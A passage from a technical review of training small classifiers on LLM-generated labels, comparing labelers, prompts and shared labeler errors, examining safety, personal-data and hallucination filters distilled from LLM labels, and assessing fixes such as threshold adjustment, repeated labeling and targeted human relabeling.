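Ali and colleagues come closer to the ideal experiment because they had human scores to test against. They took the best labeler from each of three families, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B and Llama 3.3 70B, and had all three score the same pages. They trained a small network on each labeler's scores, using the same frozen embedding model each time. Students trained on a single language reached an average correlation of about 0.74 with the human scores, and the three students trained on all the languages did only slightly worse. So the choice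 among these labelers can have made only a small difference.

On average, the students also agreed with people slightly better than their labelers did. Ali and colleagues attribute part of this to the students' continuous scores, which can distinguish pages that an LLM gives the same whole-number score, and part to the quality of the embedding model. However, the labelers' own correlations were between 0.68 and 0.70, so the labelers had little difference to pass on to the students. The experiment doesn't show how a student of the weakest LLM in the table would have done.

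### A larger labeler from the same family

Lu and Smith compared labelers that differed much more in ability. They had the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 label the same texts with the same kind of three-example prompt. They trained RoBERTa five times on each set of labels and five times on gold labels, with at most 5,000 texts per task. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative; products into four categories; sentences from party manifestos as about the past, present or future; and tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither.

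| Task | Measure | 3B labels | 7B labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Accuracy | 93.33 | 92.95 | 93.84 |
| | Macro-F1 | 93.31 | 92.94 | 93.82 |
| Products | Accuracy | 66.05 | 92.74 | 96.26 |
| | Macro-F1 | 66.62 | 92.88 | 96.23 |
| Manifestos | Accuracy | 66.02 | 71.51 | 83.56 |
| | Macro-F1 | 41.91 | 60.62 | 79.38 |
| Toxic tweets | Accuracy | 86.86 | 83.89 | 91.13 |
| | Macro-F1 | 65.18 | 56.53 | 75.24 |

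The choice of labeler made almost no difference for film reviews but a very large difference for products, where the larger model's labels removed most of the student's errors. The larger model's labels also helped on manifestos, although the student trained on them remained far behind the one trained on gold labels.

On toxic tweets, the student trained on the 7B model's labels did worse than the one trained on the 3B model's labels, with a macro-F1 of 56.53 compared with 65.18. Its scores also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.04 points compared with 1.93, but the gap between the averages is larger than this variation would usually produce. The 7B model may simply have labeled the tweets less accurately, but Lu and Smith don't report how accurate either LLM's labels were.

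The definition of hate speech may be another cause. Most tweets in this dataset are offensive but not hate speech, and the gold labels depend on where the original annotators drew the line between the two. If the larger model drew a different line and applied it more consistently, its student could learn that line more easily, just as a student copies any labeling error that follows a pattern. Testing this would require the LLMs' labels for each tweet.

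On products, by contrast, most of the remaining errors don't seem to come from a consistent fault in the 7B model's labels. The five runs of the student trained on those labels all gave the same answer for only 69% of products, compared with 95% for the student trained on gold labels. At 92.74% accuracy, the five runs together made about 36 errors per 100 products. At least 31 of those errors were on the 31 products where the runs disagreed, since at least one run must be wrong whenever they disagree. The other 5 or so errors are enough for only about 1 product in 100 that all five runs got wrong. An error copied from a consistent fault should appear in every run, so few of this student's errors can come from such a fault.

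### Strong labelers from two families

In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that changing the labeler had almost no effect. They trained LLMs to choose from a list of options without first writing out their reasoning. Some of the training labels came from Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote 16,040 questions and answered each one four times after reasoning. Each question's soft label was the share of the four answers that went to each option.

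Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the students, gained less from the training than the Qwen students did. Chen and colleagues wondered whether this was because its labels came from another model family, so they had Gemma answer the same questions with reasoning and trained the Gemma student again on those labels. The majority answers of Gemma and Qwen agreed on 85.3% of the questions.

Among capable labelers, the choice of model family can make almost no difference. With Gemma's labels instead of Qwen's, the student's accuracy was 0.8 points higher on a public benchmark of 13 human-labeled datasets and 0.1 points higher on a newer human-labeled test. On two tests whose answers came from LLMs, it was 0.1 and 0.3 points lower. These are averages over three training runs, and all the differences are within the variation between runs. In a separate comparison with a Qwen student, labels from OpenAI's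 GPT-5.5 also gave results similar to Qwen's.

The result is harder to apply to small classifiers, partly because the two sets of labels used to train the student were nearly identical. Chen and colleagues kept a question only if the labeler's majority answer matched the intended answer that Qwen set when it wrote the question. This left 10,331 questions for Qwen and 10,530 for Gemma, of which 9,558 were the same. Both labelers' majority answers matched the intended answer on those shared questions, so the labels were identical. The filter had removed most of the questions on which the choice of labeler could have mattered.

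The student also received about 54,000 other training examples that were the same in both versions. When Chen and colleagues left out more than half of these, the student trained on Gemma's labels scored higher on each of the same four tests, though still by a small margin of 0.1 to 1.0 points.

Finally, the student could already do most of the tasks. Gemma's accuracy on the newer human-labeled test was 79.2% before any of this training and 80.2% after all of it. Since the full training added only one point, replacing part of the labels can't change much. A BERT student has to learn what a category means from its labels, so it depends on them much more.

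In the same study, whether the labeler reasoned before answering had a larger effect than its model family. Chen and colleagues compared training a Qwen student on Qwen's reasoned answers with training it on Qwen's immediate answers to the same questions. The immediate answers made the student 1.2 to 2.4 points less accurate on the tests they report. Turning off reasoning also changed more labels than switching to another company's model. Across all the questions, Qwen's immediate answers matched its reasoned ones 79.9% of the time, while GPT-5.5's answers matched them 87.8% of the time.

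### Different prompts for the same labeler

The prompt can have an even larger effect. Merdjanovska and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to mark the entities in the news texts of NoiseBench with three prompts. The basic prompt described each entity type in one sentence, and the schema prompt was more complex. The third came from EvoPrompt, a method that automatically revises a prompt over several rounds. The texts, the labeler and the student stayed the same. The table shows how the labeler's errors divided among four kinds, and the F1 of the XLM-RoBERTa student.

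| | Schema prompt | EvoPrompt | Basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the labels | 85.0 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| Errors that are invented entities | 16.1% | 18.9% | 43.1% |
| Errors that are missed entities | 27.2% | 20.7% | 17.0% |
| Errors that are wrong types | 28.5% | 50.2% | 31.9% |
| Errors that are wrong boundaries | 28.2% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| F1 of the student | 84.4 | 75.4 | 71.6 |

The same model labeled differently under each of the three prompts. With the basic prompt, its most common error was inventing entities, while with EvoPrompt, half of its errors were entities given the wrong type. One student's F1 was 12.8 points lower with labels from the worst prompt than with labels from the best. The other student, DistilBERT, lost 11.3 points.

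These figures give the labeler's approximate precision and recall, if a wrong type or boundary counts as both a false positive and a false negative. Precision was about 0.86 and recall about 0.84 with the schema prompt, compared with about 0.72 and 0.79 with the basic prompt. For every 100 real entities, the labeler invented about 3 with the schema prompt and 16 with the basic one. Overall, the same model marked slightly too few entities with the schema prompt and about 10% too many with the basic one.

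Merdjanovska and colleagues also compared labelers from different model families, in a setup close to the ideal experiment. They had gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B each label the training texts of BC5CDR, the biomedical dataset, using DiZiNER, another method that revises the instructions automatically. The texts, method and students were the same for both models, but the final wording of the instructions may have differed.

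| | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the labels | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Approximate precision of the labels | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Approximate recall of the labels | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1 of the XLM-RoBERTa student | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| F1 of the DistilBERT student | 70.1 | 68.7 |

Qwen invented more than three times as many diseases and chemicals as gpt-oss, but both labelers had about the same recall. The two XLM-RoBERTa students had the same F1, and the DistilBERT students differed by 1.4 points. Changing the labeler had much less effect here than changing the prompt did on NoiseBench. The students may still have had different balances of precision and recall.

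Labels with a higher F1 didn't always produce a better student. On OntoNotes, gpt-oss's labels with the basic prompt had an F1 of 67.0 and Qwen's labels with DiZiNER had 60.7, but the XLM-RoBERTa students trained on them scored 60.8 and 61.4. Qwen's errors on this dataset were mostly missed entities, while gpt-oss's were more evenly mixed. The best labels still produced the best XLM-RoBERTa student on all four datasets, so label F1 is a useful guide when the differences are large.

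### Errors that labelers share

A new labeler can only change the student's training data where it disagrees with the old one. Suppose two labelers answer a yes-or-no question, are right on shares A and B of the texts, and agree on a share g. The sum A + B counts the texts that both get right twice and the texts on which they disagree once, so

A + B = 2 × (share both get right) + (1 − g)

When both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they also agree. Subtracting the share that both get right from g therefore gives

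share both get wrong = (1 + g − A − B) / 2

Two labelers that are each right on 90% of texts would agree on 82% of texts if their errors were unrelated, and both would be wrong on only 1%. If they agree on 94%, both are wrong on 7%. Switching from one to the other would then correct 3 labels in every 100, introduce 3 new errors and leave 7 errors unchanged.

Recent LLMs from different developers agree very often on questions with explicit rules. For one of their tests, Chen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K3, write questions such as whether a ferry company's policy allows a certain dog on deck. The three models that had not written a question then answered it without seeing the intended answer. All three gave the intended answer on 1,472 of the 1,546 questions (95%). A project with a similar task would get nearly the same labels from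 any of the four models. The models could still agree on wrong answers, however, and Chen and colleagues had not yet had people check them.

Switching labelers mostly changes labels that were already unstable. Qwen3.8-27B gave the same answer all four times on 83% of the questions it had written, and GPT-5.5 agreed with 94% of those answers. On the other 17%, GPT-5.5 agreed with Qwen's most common answer only 59% of the time, so these questions accounted for almost 60% of the disagreements between the two models. Switching labelers therefore leaves most confident labels unchanged, including the confident mistakes.

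Some of these shared mistakes follow a pattern that a student could learn. Blevins and colleagues found that the LLMs overlooked the same kinds of detail in the annotation guidelines, such as the rule that countries and similar political units count as organizations, not locations. The LLMs that Posada and colleagues tested on clinical notes all had low precision on hospitals, and all six LLMs in the study of homelessness flagged too many texts as opposing housing.

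Reasoning can also lead models from different families to the same mistake. Chen and colleagues found that after reasoning, LLMs often read hedged statements more literally than people do. For example, human annotators accepted that someone who "seemed tongue-tied" couldn't speak, while the reasoning models tended to say that this didn't follow. On CommitmentBank, a dataset of such inferences, reasoning lowered Gemma's accuracy by 7 points and Qwen's by 20. If either model labeled such texts with reasoning on, its student would probably learn the stricter reading, and switching to the other model would not fully prevent this.

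## What happens when safety and privacy filters are trained on LLM labels?

Many classifiers that developers now train on LLM labels are filters. A guard model blocks harmful messages going into or out of a chatbot. Other filters look for personal data or for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in an LLM's answer. Harmful prompts and exposed card numbers are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a slight tendency to over-flag can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

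### Rare targets and unequal costs

The classifier from the complaints example has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.085. At a prevalence of 1%, its precision is only about 0.09. If an LLM with these rates labeled 10,000 prompts, it would flag 80 of the 100 harmful ones and about 842 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of the student's positive training examples would be mislabeled. To reach a precision of 0.5 with the same recall, the labeler would need a false positive rate of about 0.008.

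If those errors are random, the student can still rank the prompts well, but its threshold is harder to set. Suppose missing a harmful prompt is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging a prompt is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being harmful, so the threshold would be 0.048 if the student's probabilities were accurate. But this labeler's student learns a score of 0.085 for prompts that are certainly harmless, so a threshold of 0.048 would flag everything. The right threshold for this student is about 0.12.

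Overall agreement between two labelers is also misleading when unsafe answers are rare. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Meta's guard model Llama Guard and a judge based on DeepSeek each assessed 400 answers to harmful requests. They agreed on 90.25% of the answers, but Llama Guard labeled 62 unsafe and the other judge 49, with only 36 in common. If a developer used each to label a training set of these answers, fewer than half of those marked unsafe in either set would be marked unsafe in both.

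### Six students of one guard model

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a safety filter trained on LLM labels. The filter is designed to run quickly without a graphics processor, and it sorts harmful prompts into seven categories: physical harm, hate and defamation, sexual content, self-harm, sensitive information, harmful advice and illicit acts.

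The researchers compared candidate labelers on prompts with independent gold labels, leaving out models above 8 billion parameters because their hardware couldn't run them efficiently. Llama Guard 3 8B had the highest macro-F1 (0.517) and flagged the fewest harmless prompts (6.8%). It then labeled about 97,000 prompts in roughly eight hours, 68% of them as safe. The researchers also divided the training data by whether its license allowed commercial use, which is what "license-aware" refers to. Adding the noncommercial data made little difference to macro-F1.

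The next table shows the six students' scores on prompts outside the training set, with the gap to the labeler in brackets. The standard test has 1,176 prompts and the adversarial test has 3,000, all harmful, so the false positive rate comes from a separate set of 600 harmless prompts.

| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, standard | Macro-F1, adversarial | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
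| Llama Guard 3 8B (labeler) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.503 (−0.053) | 0.568 (−0.020) | 0.038 (−0.010) |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 (−0.056) | 0.618 (+0.030) | 0.103 (+0.055) |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 (−0.057) | 0.596 (+0.008) | 0.207 (+0.159) |
| Word-based regression | – | 0.529 (−0.027) | 0.533 (−0.055) | 0.252 (+0.204) |
| BiLSTM | 4 million | 0.439 (−0.117) | 0.477 (−0.111) | 0.203 (+0.155) |
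| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.451 (−0.105) | 0.502 (−0.086) | 0.208 (+0.160) |

The students' false positive rates ranged from 3.8% to 25.2%, although they all learned from the same labeler. The macro-F1 scores do not reflect this difference because they come from tests with no harmless prompts. The word-based classifier came closest to the labeler on the standard test, yet it flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts. Cruz Filho and colleagues warn that many of the smaller differences in macro-F1 are within sampling error.

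They also report how well three of the models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, regardless of category. The last column below shows the calculated precision if only 1% of prompts were harmful.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision on the test | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (labeler) | 0.736 | 0.048 | 0.993 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.708 | 0.038 | 0.994 | 0.16 |
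| DistilBERT | 0.771 | 0.103 | 0.986 | 0.07 |

If only 1% of prompts were harmful, most of the prompts these models block would be harmless. Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude from the test precision that almost none are, which is true of their test, where 91% of the prompts are harmful. At 1% prevalence, DistilBERT's precision would also be less than half the Qwen student's, although the two look almost identical on the test. All three models would probably do somewhat better on real traffic than these figures suggest, because the researchers favored harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

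The Qwen student performed much like its labeler but flagged slightly fewer prompts, which gave it lower recall and fewer false alarms (23 compared with the labeler's 29, a difference that could be chance). DistilBERT flagged more prompts than the labeler, both harmful and harmless. It missed 1,319 harmful prompts while the labeler missed 1,520, so it must have caught at least 201 that the labeler missed. The researchers don't report how many prompts both missed.

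Part of DistilBERT's over-flagging probably comes from its training, not from its labeler. To help with rare categories, the researchers gave positive examples extra weight. If each positive example counts w times, and the labeler flags a share q of similar prompts, the student learns the score

w·q / (w·q + 1 − q)

This exceeds 0.5 when q is above 1 / (1 + w). Self-harm, the rarest category, had about 1,300 examples and a weight of roughly 8.6 under the published formula. A student trained with that weight flags a prompt for self-harm if the labeler would have flagged more than about a tenth of similar prompts.

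Training TextCNN without the weights supports this explanation. Its false positive rate fell from 0.167 to 0.090, but its recall also fell, from 0.487 to 0.260. Cruz Filho and colleagues suggest that the weighting may have helped the Qwen student avoid false alarms, but in this test it caused more of them.

### Categories that the labeler leaves out

When the researchers compared labelers, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 largely failed to assign two of the seven categories, self-harm and sensitive information. This was one of their reasons for rejecting it.

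A student can't learn a category that its labeler never assigns, however much data it has. In the earlier formula, the labeler's miss rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0, so the student learns a score of 0 for every prompt and lowering the threshold can't help. If the labeler finds 2% of self-harm prompts, the student could in theory still rank such prompts above others. But with 1,300 self-harm prompts in the training set, it would have only 26 positive examples, and even a clear case would score about 0.02. Missing these prompts would barely lower overall accuracy, because they are just over 1% of the data.

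The smaller model's failure may have depended on how the researchers ran the comparison. In the final evaluation, its F1 was 0.616 on self-harm, compared with 0.684 for the larger model, and 0.417 on sensitive information, compared with 0.389. Cruz Filho and colleagues don't explain why the smaller model's results changed. They also didn't train students on its labels, so the effect of a missing category on a student is an inference.

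The larger model also often failed to flag sensitive information in a set of artificial texts that all contained personal data, so the researchers added that label to all 1,711 of them. It gave two categories to only 13 of the 25,997 harmful prompts in the commercial data, and the Qwen student never gave a test prompt two categories. Students with a separate score for each category did so in 4.5% to 8.2% of their harmful verdicts, but the gold labels had only one category per prompt, so the test couldn't show whether these combinations were right.

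The cause of low recall is less obvious for harmful advice. On the full test, recall for this category was only about 0.14, both for the labeler and for much smaller students. Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that a failure shared by such different models must come from the definition of the category. But all the students learned from the same labeler, so they may have learned to miss the same prompts. The two explanations may also be connected, because the researchers defined harmful advice more broadly than Llama Guard's category for specialized advice and then translated Llama Guard's labels into their scheme. Llama Guard therefore had no matching label for prompts that fit only the broader definition. Training a student on human labels would help separate the explanations.

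### Written definitions of personal data

In filters for personal data, the labeling definition strongly affects both the student and the test used to judge it. In the clinical notes labeled by Gemini, different definitions of "hospital" complicated the comparison between models. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) directly addresses such disagreements in labeling personally identifiable information (PII).

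Researchers wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 kinds of identifier, such as passport, phone and credit card numbers. Each definition sets out what counts, what evidence the text must contain, which characters to mark and how to treat unusual cases. For example, the last four digits of a card count if the text says what they are, but a number in credit card format doesn't if the text says it's an order number. GPT-5 Mini applied the definitions to 1.12 million texts from 77 public datasets, and a student with 141 million parameters learned from the new labels.

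GPT-5 Mini also relabeled two test sets, AI4Privacy and Nemotron-PII. In AI4Privacy, it mostly removed positives. For five kinds of identifier, between 59% and 86% of all positives appeared only in the original labels. For example, the original labels marked a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. In Nemotron-PII, GPT-5 Mini mainly added labels for IP addresses (numerical internet addresses) inside web links, where the original labels marked only the link.

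The table shows the student's recall measured against each set of labels, with the same student output in both columns. The researchers had set a threshold for each identifier so that the student wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations.

| Identifier | Test set | Recall, new labels | Recall, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security number | AI4Privacy | 0.923 | 0.237 |
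| Driver's license number | AI4Privacy | 0.909 | 0.306 |
| Tax number | AI4Privacy | 0.854 | 0.394 |
| Passport number | AI4Privacy | 0.967 | 0.740 |
| Credit card number | AI4Privacy | 0.976 | 0.955 |
| IP address | Nemotron-PII | 0.986 | 0.999 |

For social security numbers, recall falls by 69 percentage points when only the test labels are switched from GPT-5 Mini's to the original ones. The student learned GPT-5 Mini's rule that an unexplained number doesn't count as a social security number, so it misses most of the examples that the original labels mark as positive.

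The student did not learn this rule for credit cards. At least 59% of the credit card positives appear only in the original labels, yet the student found 95.5% of all the positives in those labels. It must therefore have flagged more than nine in ten of the texts from which GPT-5 Mini had removed the credit card label. Judged by GPT-5 Mini's labels, the student's precision on credit cards in this test set is below one half. The threshold may be responsible, because it came from conversations in which such unexplained numbers are probably rare, and a false positive rate of 0.1% there doesn't guarantee a low rate in other kinds of traffic.

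Hsu and Berlin also point to an error that another model may have inherited from its training labels. NVIDIA's GLiNER detector, which was trained on the training part of Nemotron-PII, found 99.5% of the IP addresses marked in the original test labels but only 72.1% of those marked in the new ones. This implies that it found only about one in twenty of the addresses inside web links, which its training labels had left unmarked. However, Fastino's detector also missed nearly all of these addresses. Training a second copy of the NVIDIA model on the new labels would make the comparison more convincing.

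GPT-5 Mini labeled the training texts, the relabeled tests and the conversations used to set the thresholds, so the new-label scores partly measure how closely the student matches GPT-5 Mini. However, the student had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons under the original labels, which it had never seen. Two newer LLMs checked a sample of the positives GPT-5 Mini had removed and agreed with it on 68% and 72% of them. The disputed removals include some likely mistakes. For example, GPT-5 Mini removed the positive label from a number in the format of a Swiss social security number because the text didn't say what the number was. If it does this regularly, the student will probably learn to miss such numbers too.

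This audit matters because a drop in positive labels doesn't necessarily mean the labels have improved. In *Protect* (2025), a study of guard models for companies, the LLM labeler changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly by removing positives. The paper describes these changes as corrections of false positives, but a labeler that missed real violations would produce the same pattern.

### Few studies change the labeler

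Few studies of guard models or hallucination detectors train the same student on labels from different LLMs and then measure its errors. Developers usually settle on one labeler. *DT-Guard* (2026), for instance, describes a guard model whose labels came from GLM-5.1 and then went through rounds of voting and expert checks. In *HalluCounter*, Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues (2025) compared three LLMs on 500 answers that people had checked for hallucinations. The LLMs matched the human labels 89.4%, 89.6% and 89.8% of the time, so the best and worst differed by two answers. The researchers chose Qwen2.5-32B because it was open and cheaper to run. The three LLMs could still have differed in precision and recall, and only Qwen produced the main training labels.

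*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) compares two sources of labels for training a student to identify the words that make a prompt unsafe. One version learned from labels that marked a word unsafe only if three small LLMs all agreed, and the other learned from the researchers' own labeling method. The second version did substantially better on human-labeled tests. Requiring all three LLMs to agree may have left many unsafe words out of the first version's labels. If each LLM independently found 80% of the unsafe words, all three would agree on only about 51% of them.

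In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained students to detect hallucinations by marking wrong tokens in solutions to math problems. When both students flagged about 4% of the tokens in correct solutions, the one trained on labels from o4-mini alone performed worse than the one trained on a weighted combination of several LLMs' labels. The comparison was biased toward the combination, because the researchers had chosen its weights to match labels from GPT-5 and o3, which also provided the test labels.

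The false alarms in this study follow the same pattern as DistilBERT's. The combined labels wrongly marked only about 0.01% of the tokens in correct solutions, but the students marked between 1.3% and 5.2% on one of the tests. Min and colleagues also gave the rare positives extra weight in training. In both studies, the students' false positive rates would be a poor guide to their labelers' rates.

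In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared LLM labels with human ones by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on each to judge whether an answer was faithful to a set of source documents. The LLM's labels were only 74.9% accurate, yet they lowered the student's F1 by just two points, from 0.663 with human labels to 0.643. The task was evidently hard for this student with either set of labels. Even with human labels, it over-flagged, with a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77. The researchers had chosen its threshold to maximize F1, which favors flagging more when a classifier is weak.

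The labeler's instructions can also cause over-flagging. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 check names, dates and citations with a web search. To measure its errors, they inserted 904 false details into rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. At these rates, if one detail in ten were false, only 36% of the details Claude flagged would be false.

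Obeso and colleagues prompted Claude to be skeptical of obscure claims and to answer "Insufficient Information" when it could not verify one, and they counted that answer as a hallucination. True but obscure facts are therefore likely to be mislabeled repeatedly, and a student could learn to treat obscurity as a sign of falsehood. When the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4's test labels with those of the stronger Claude Opus 4, the student's ranking score rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923. They did not retrain the student on Opus 4's labels, so the experiment can't show whether training on better labels would reduce its false alarms.

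## Which methods reduce the errors a student inherits?

A new threshold may be enough to fix a student that flags too many texts of every kind, but a student that has learned a false rule about refunds needs better labels. Each method for improving labels finds only some of the wrong ones.

### A general tendency to flag too much or too little

Adjusting the threshold is the easiest fix because it takes a few hundred gold labels and no retraining. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a student on labels from an LLM that flagged too many messages overall but never flagged sarcastic complaints. The company then has people label 400 new messages and sorts them by the student's score.

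| Student's score | Ordinary complaints | Sarcastic complaints | Other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 22 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| Below 0.5 | 3 | 19 | 230 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the student flags 78 complaints and 70 other messages, so its precision is 0.53 and its recall is 0.78. Raising the threshold to 0.6 misses 6 more complaints but removes 50 false alarms. Precision rises to 0.78 and recall falls only to 0.72.

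Changing the threshold does not help with the sarcastic complaints, because the student learned from the labeler's misses to rank them near the bottom. Nearly all of them score below 0.5, along with 230 messages that are not complaints. If the complaints in that group are evenly mixed with the other messages, lowering the threshold adds about ten false alarms for each complaint it finds.

People have to label the messages used to adjust the threshold. If the LLM that labeled the training data labeled these too, its excess positives would count as correct, and 0.5 would look like a good threshold. A student with several categories needs a separate threshold for each.

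### Answers that change from run to run

Averaging several answers to the same text reduces the randomness in an LLM's labels. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) treat each answer as a fixed value plus random noise with variance σ². If the noise in separate answers is unrelated, averaging k answers reduces the noise variance to σ²/k. They prove that when the student is a linear regression, the random differences between separately trained students also shrink in proportion to 1/k.

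Together with their formula for the student's error, this gives

student's expected squared error = B + c·σ²/k + noise in the gold values

B is the average squared distance between the labeler's fixed values and the true ones, and c shrinks as the training set grows. Averaging the labeler's answers reduces only the middle term. A labeler that makes the same mistake every time has a large B, and collecting more answers doesn't change it.

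For example, suppose an LLM scores every study goal one point too high on average, and its answers have a variance of 0.5. A single answer has an expected squared error of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Averaging five answers reduces this to 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, but averaging more answers can't bring it below 1.

With hard labels, a majority vote replaces the average. Voting makes a labeler more consistent, including on messages it usually gets wrong. If an LLM answers a vague message correctly 70% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 84% of the time, but if it answers correctly only 30% of the time, the majority is right just 16% of the time.

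Labeling each text several times and keeping the most common answer is most useful when texts are scarce, because the student already does something similar when it learns the most common label among similar texts. According to the formula, labeling 1,000 texts five times reduces a linear student's random error about as much as labeling 5,000 different texts once, but the 5,000 texts would also show the student more variety. In the social-science tasks, removing GPT-4's unstable labels barely changed the student's F1.

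Developers use repeated labeling in practice. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), for instance, DeepSeek-V3 labeled the emotions in each text three times. People checked the quality of the majority labels before four smaller models learned from them.

Cui and Pei tested averaging on language models by distilling GPT-2 into DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. Averaging five responses per question, instead of using one, raised the similarity of the student's answers to the reference answers from 0.319 to 0.365. However, the variance between separately trained students did not shrink, going from 0.015 to 0.017. Both models are old and very small, and they wrote free text instead of choosing a class. The paper also reports a drop in "systematic noise", but it uses this term for noise that distillation adds, not for mistakes that a labeler repeats.

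Cui and Pei's other method combines the labeler's answers with the student's own, giving more weight to whichever varies less. This minimizes the variance of the combination. But a labeler that always makes the same mistake hardly varies, so the method would give it the most weight.

### Labels that the LLM is unsure about

Human labels can remove mistakes that remain after repeated labeling, but they are expensive, so developers have to choose which texts people label. Lu and Smith tested two ways to choose these texts, using Qwen2.5-7B as the labeler and RoBERTa as the student.

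The entropy method uses the probability p that the LLM gives to each class. Entropy is −Σ p·log p. It is 0 when the LLM puts all its probability on one class and highest when it gives every class the same probability. Lu and Smith replaced the LLM's labels with gold labels for the 5% or 25% of texts with the highest entropy.

In the consistency method, the LLM labels each text several times with different examples in the prompt. Any text on which its answers differ gets the gold label instead. The table shows the students' macro-F1.

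| Task | LLM labels | Entropy method | Consistency method | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 92.88 | 91.85 | 95.15 | 96.23 |
| Manifestos | 60.62 | 62.48 | 77.97 | 79.38 |
| Toxic tweets | 56.53 | 61.42 | 74.05 | 75.24 |

The consistency method closed more than 90% of the gap to gold labels on manifestos and toxic tweets, and about two thirds of it on products. The entropy method helped much less. It gained 4.9 points on toxic tweets, which is about as much as results normally vary between training runs, and accuracy on that task fell from 83.9% to 81.6%.

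Both methods add gold labels, so the gains don't come from filtering alone. Lu and Smith don't report how many labels the consistency method replaced. If Qwen changed its answer on half of the tweets, half of the training labels would be human gold labels, and a student might do nearly as well with gold labels on a random half. Measuring the benefit of choosing the texts would require comparing the method with one that puts the same number of gold labels on random texts.

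*RED-CT* (Farr, Manzonelli and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of combining an LLM's labels with experts' labels. GPT-3.5 labeled the training texts for four tasks, and experts' labels then replaced 10% of its labels. In one version, the researchers picked the 10% at random. In another, they picked the texts for which the LLM's top two labels had the closest log probabilities, and they also trained the student on soft labels. The student was RoBERTa-large, and the scores are F1 averaged over the classes, weighted by class size.

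| Task | GPT-3.5 itself | Student, LLM labels only | Student, random 10% from experts | Student, least confident 10% from experts and soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 0.667 | 0.626 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| Misinformation | 0.761 | 0.653 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| Ideology | 0.579 | 0.567 | 0.597 | 0.626 |
| Humor | 0.565 | 0.534 | 0.555 | 0.571 |

Expert labels on randomly chosen texts produced slightly more than half of the total improvement. The rest came from choosing which texts the experts labeled and from using soft labels, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Much of the gain in Lu and Smith's experiment may likewise come from having more gold labels, regardless of which texts received them.

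Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of some errors. Farr and colleagues found that on some tasks GPT-3.5 was consistently wrong about one class. Its least confident labels fell mostly in a single class, so the experts spent their time on that class and the soft labels made the error worse. Selecting the least confident 10% of each class instead greatly improved accuracy on the tasks with this problem and slightly reduced it on the others.

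Entropy and the gap between an LLM's top two labels don't reveal mistakes the LLM makes confidently. The consistency method may catch some of them, because new examples in the prompt can change how the LLM interprets a category. That could be why it did better than the entropy method, but it may simply have added more gold labels.

The consistency method made the student more stable from one training run to the next on two of Lu and Smith's tasks. The share of products on which all five runs agreed rose from 69% to 96%, compared with 95% with gold labels. For manifestos it rose from 30% to 82%, the same as with gold labels. Lu and Smith conclude that neither method makes the student stable, which is true for toxic tweets. The consistency method also takes five times as many LLM calls, because it labels each text five times.

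Human labels can also help without special selection. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compares four encoders trained on human labels, LLM labels or both. All four had a higher average F1 when trained on both than on LLM labels alone. For CTI-BERT, one of the four, training on LLM labels instead of human labels mainly reduced precision, from 0.965 to 0.922, while recall stayed at about 0.94.

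### Asking for several possible labels

When an LLM's first choice of label is wrong, its second is often right. Xia and colleagues use this to reduce errors without having people relabel the training texts. They ask the LLM for all the labels that could apply to a text, then leave the student to determine which one is correct. When GPT-3.5 sorted questions into six types, its single answer was right for 71% of the training questions. Its lists of candidates, which averaged 1.7 labels, contained the right answer for 89%.

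Suppose the LLM lists "complaint" and "question" for a message about a refund. The student first trains on a probability of 0.5 for each. Later, it might predict 0.2 for "complaint", 0.6 for "question" and 0.2 for "praise". The program drops "praise", which the LLM did not list, and rescales the other two to 0.25 and 0.75. These become the student's new targets, which the program keeps updating during training. This can work because a student learns common patterns first, so messages with clear labels help it choose between the candidate labels for ambiguous ones.

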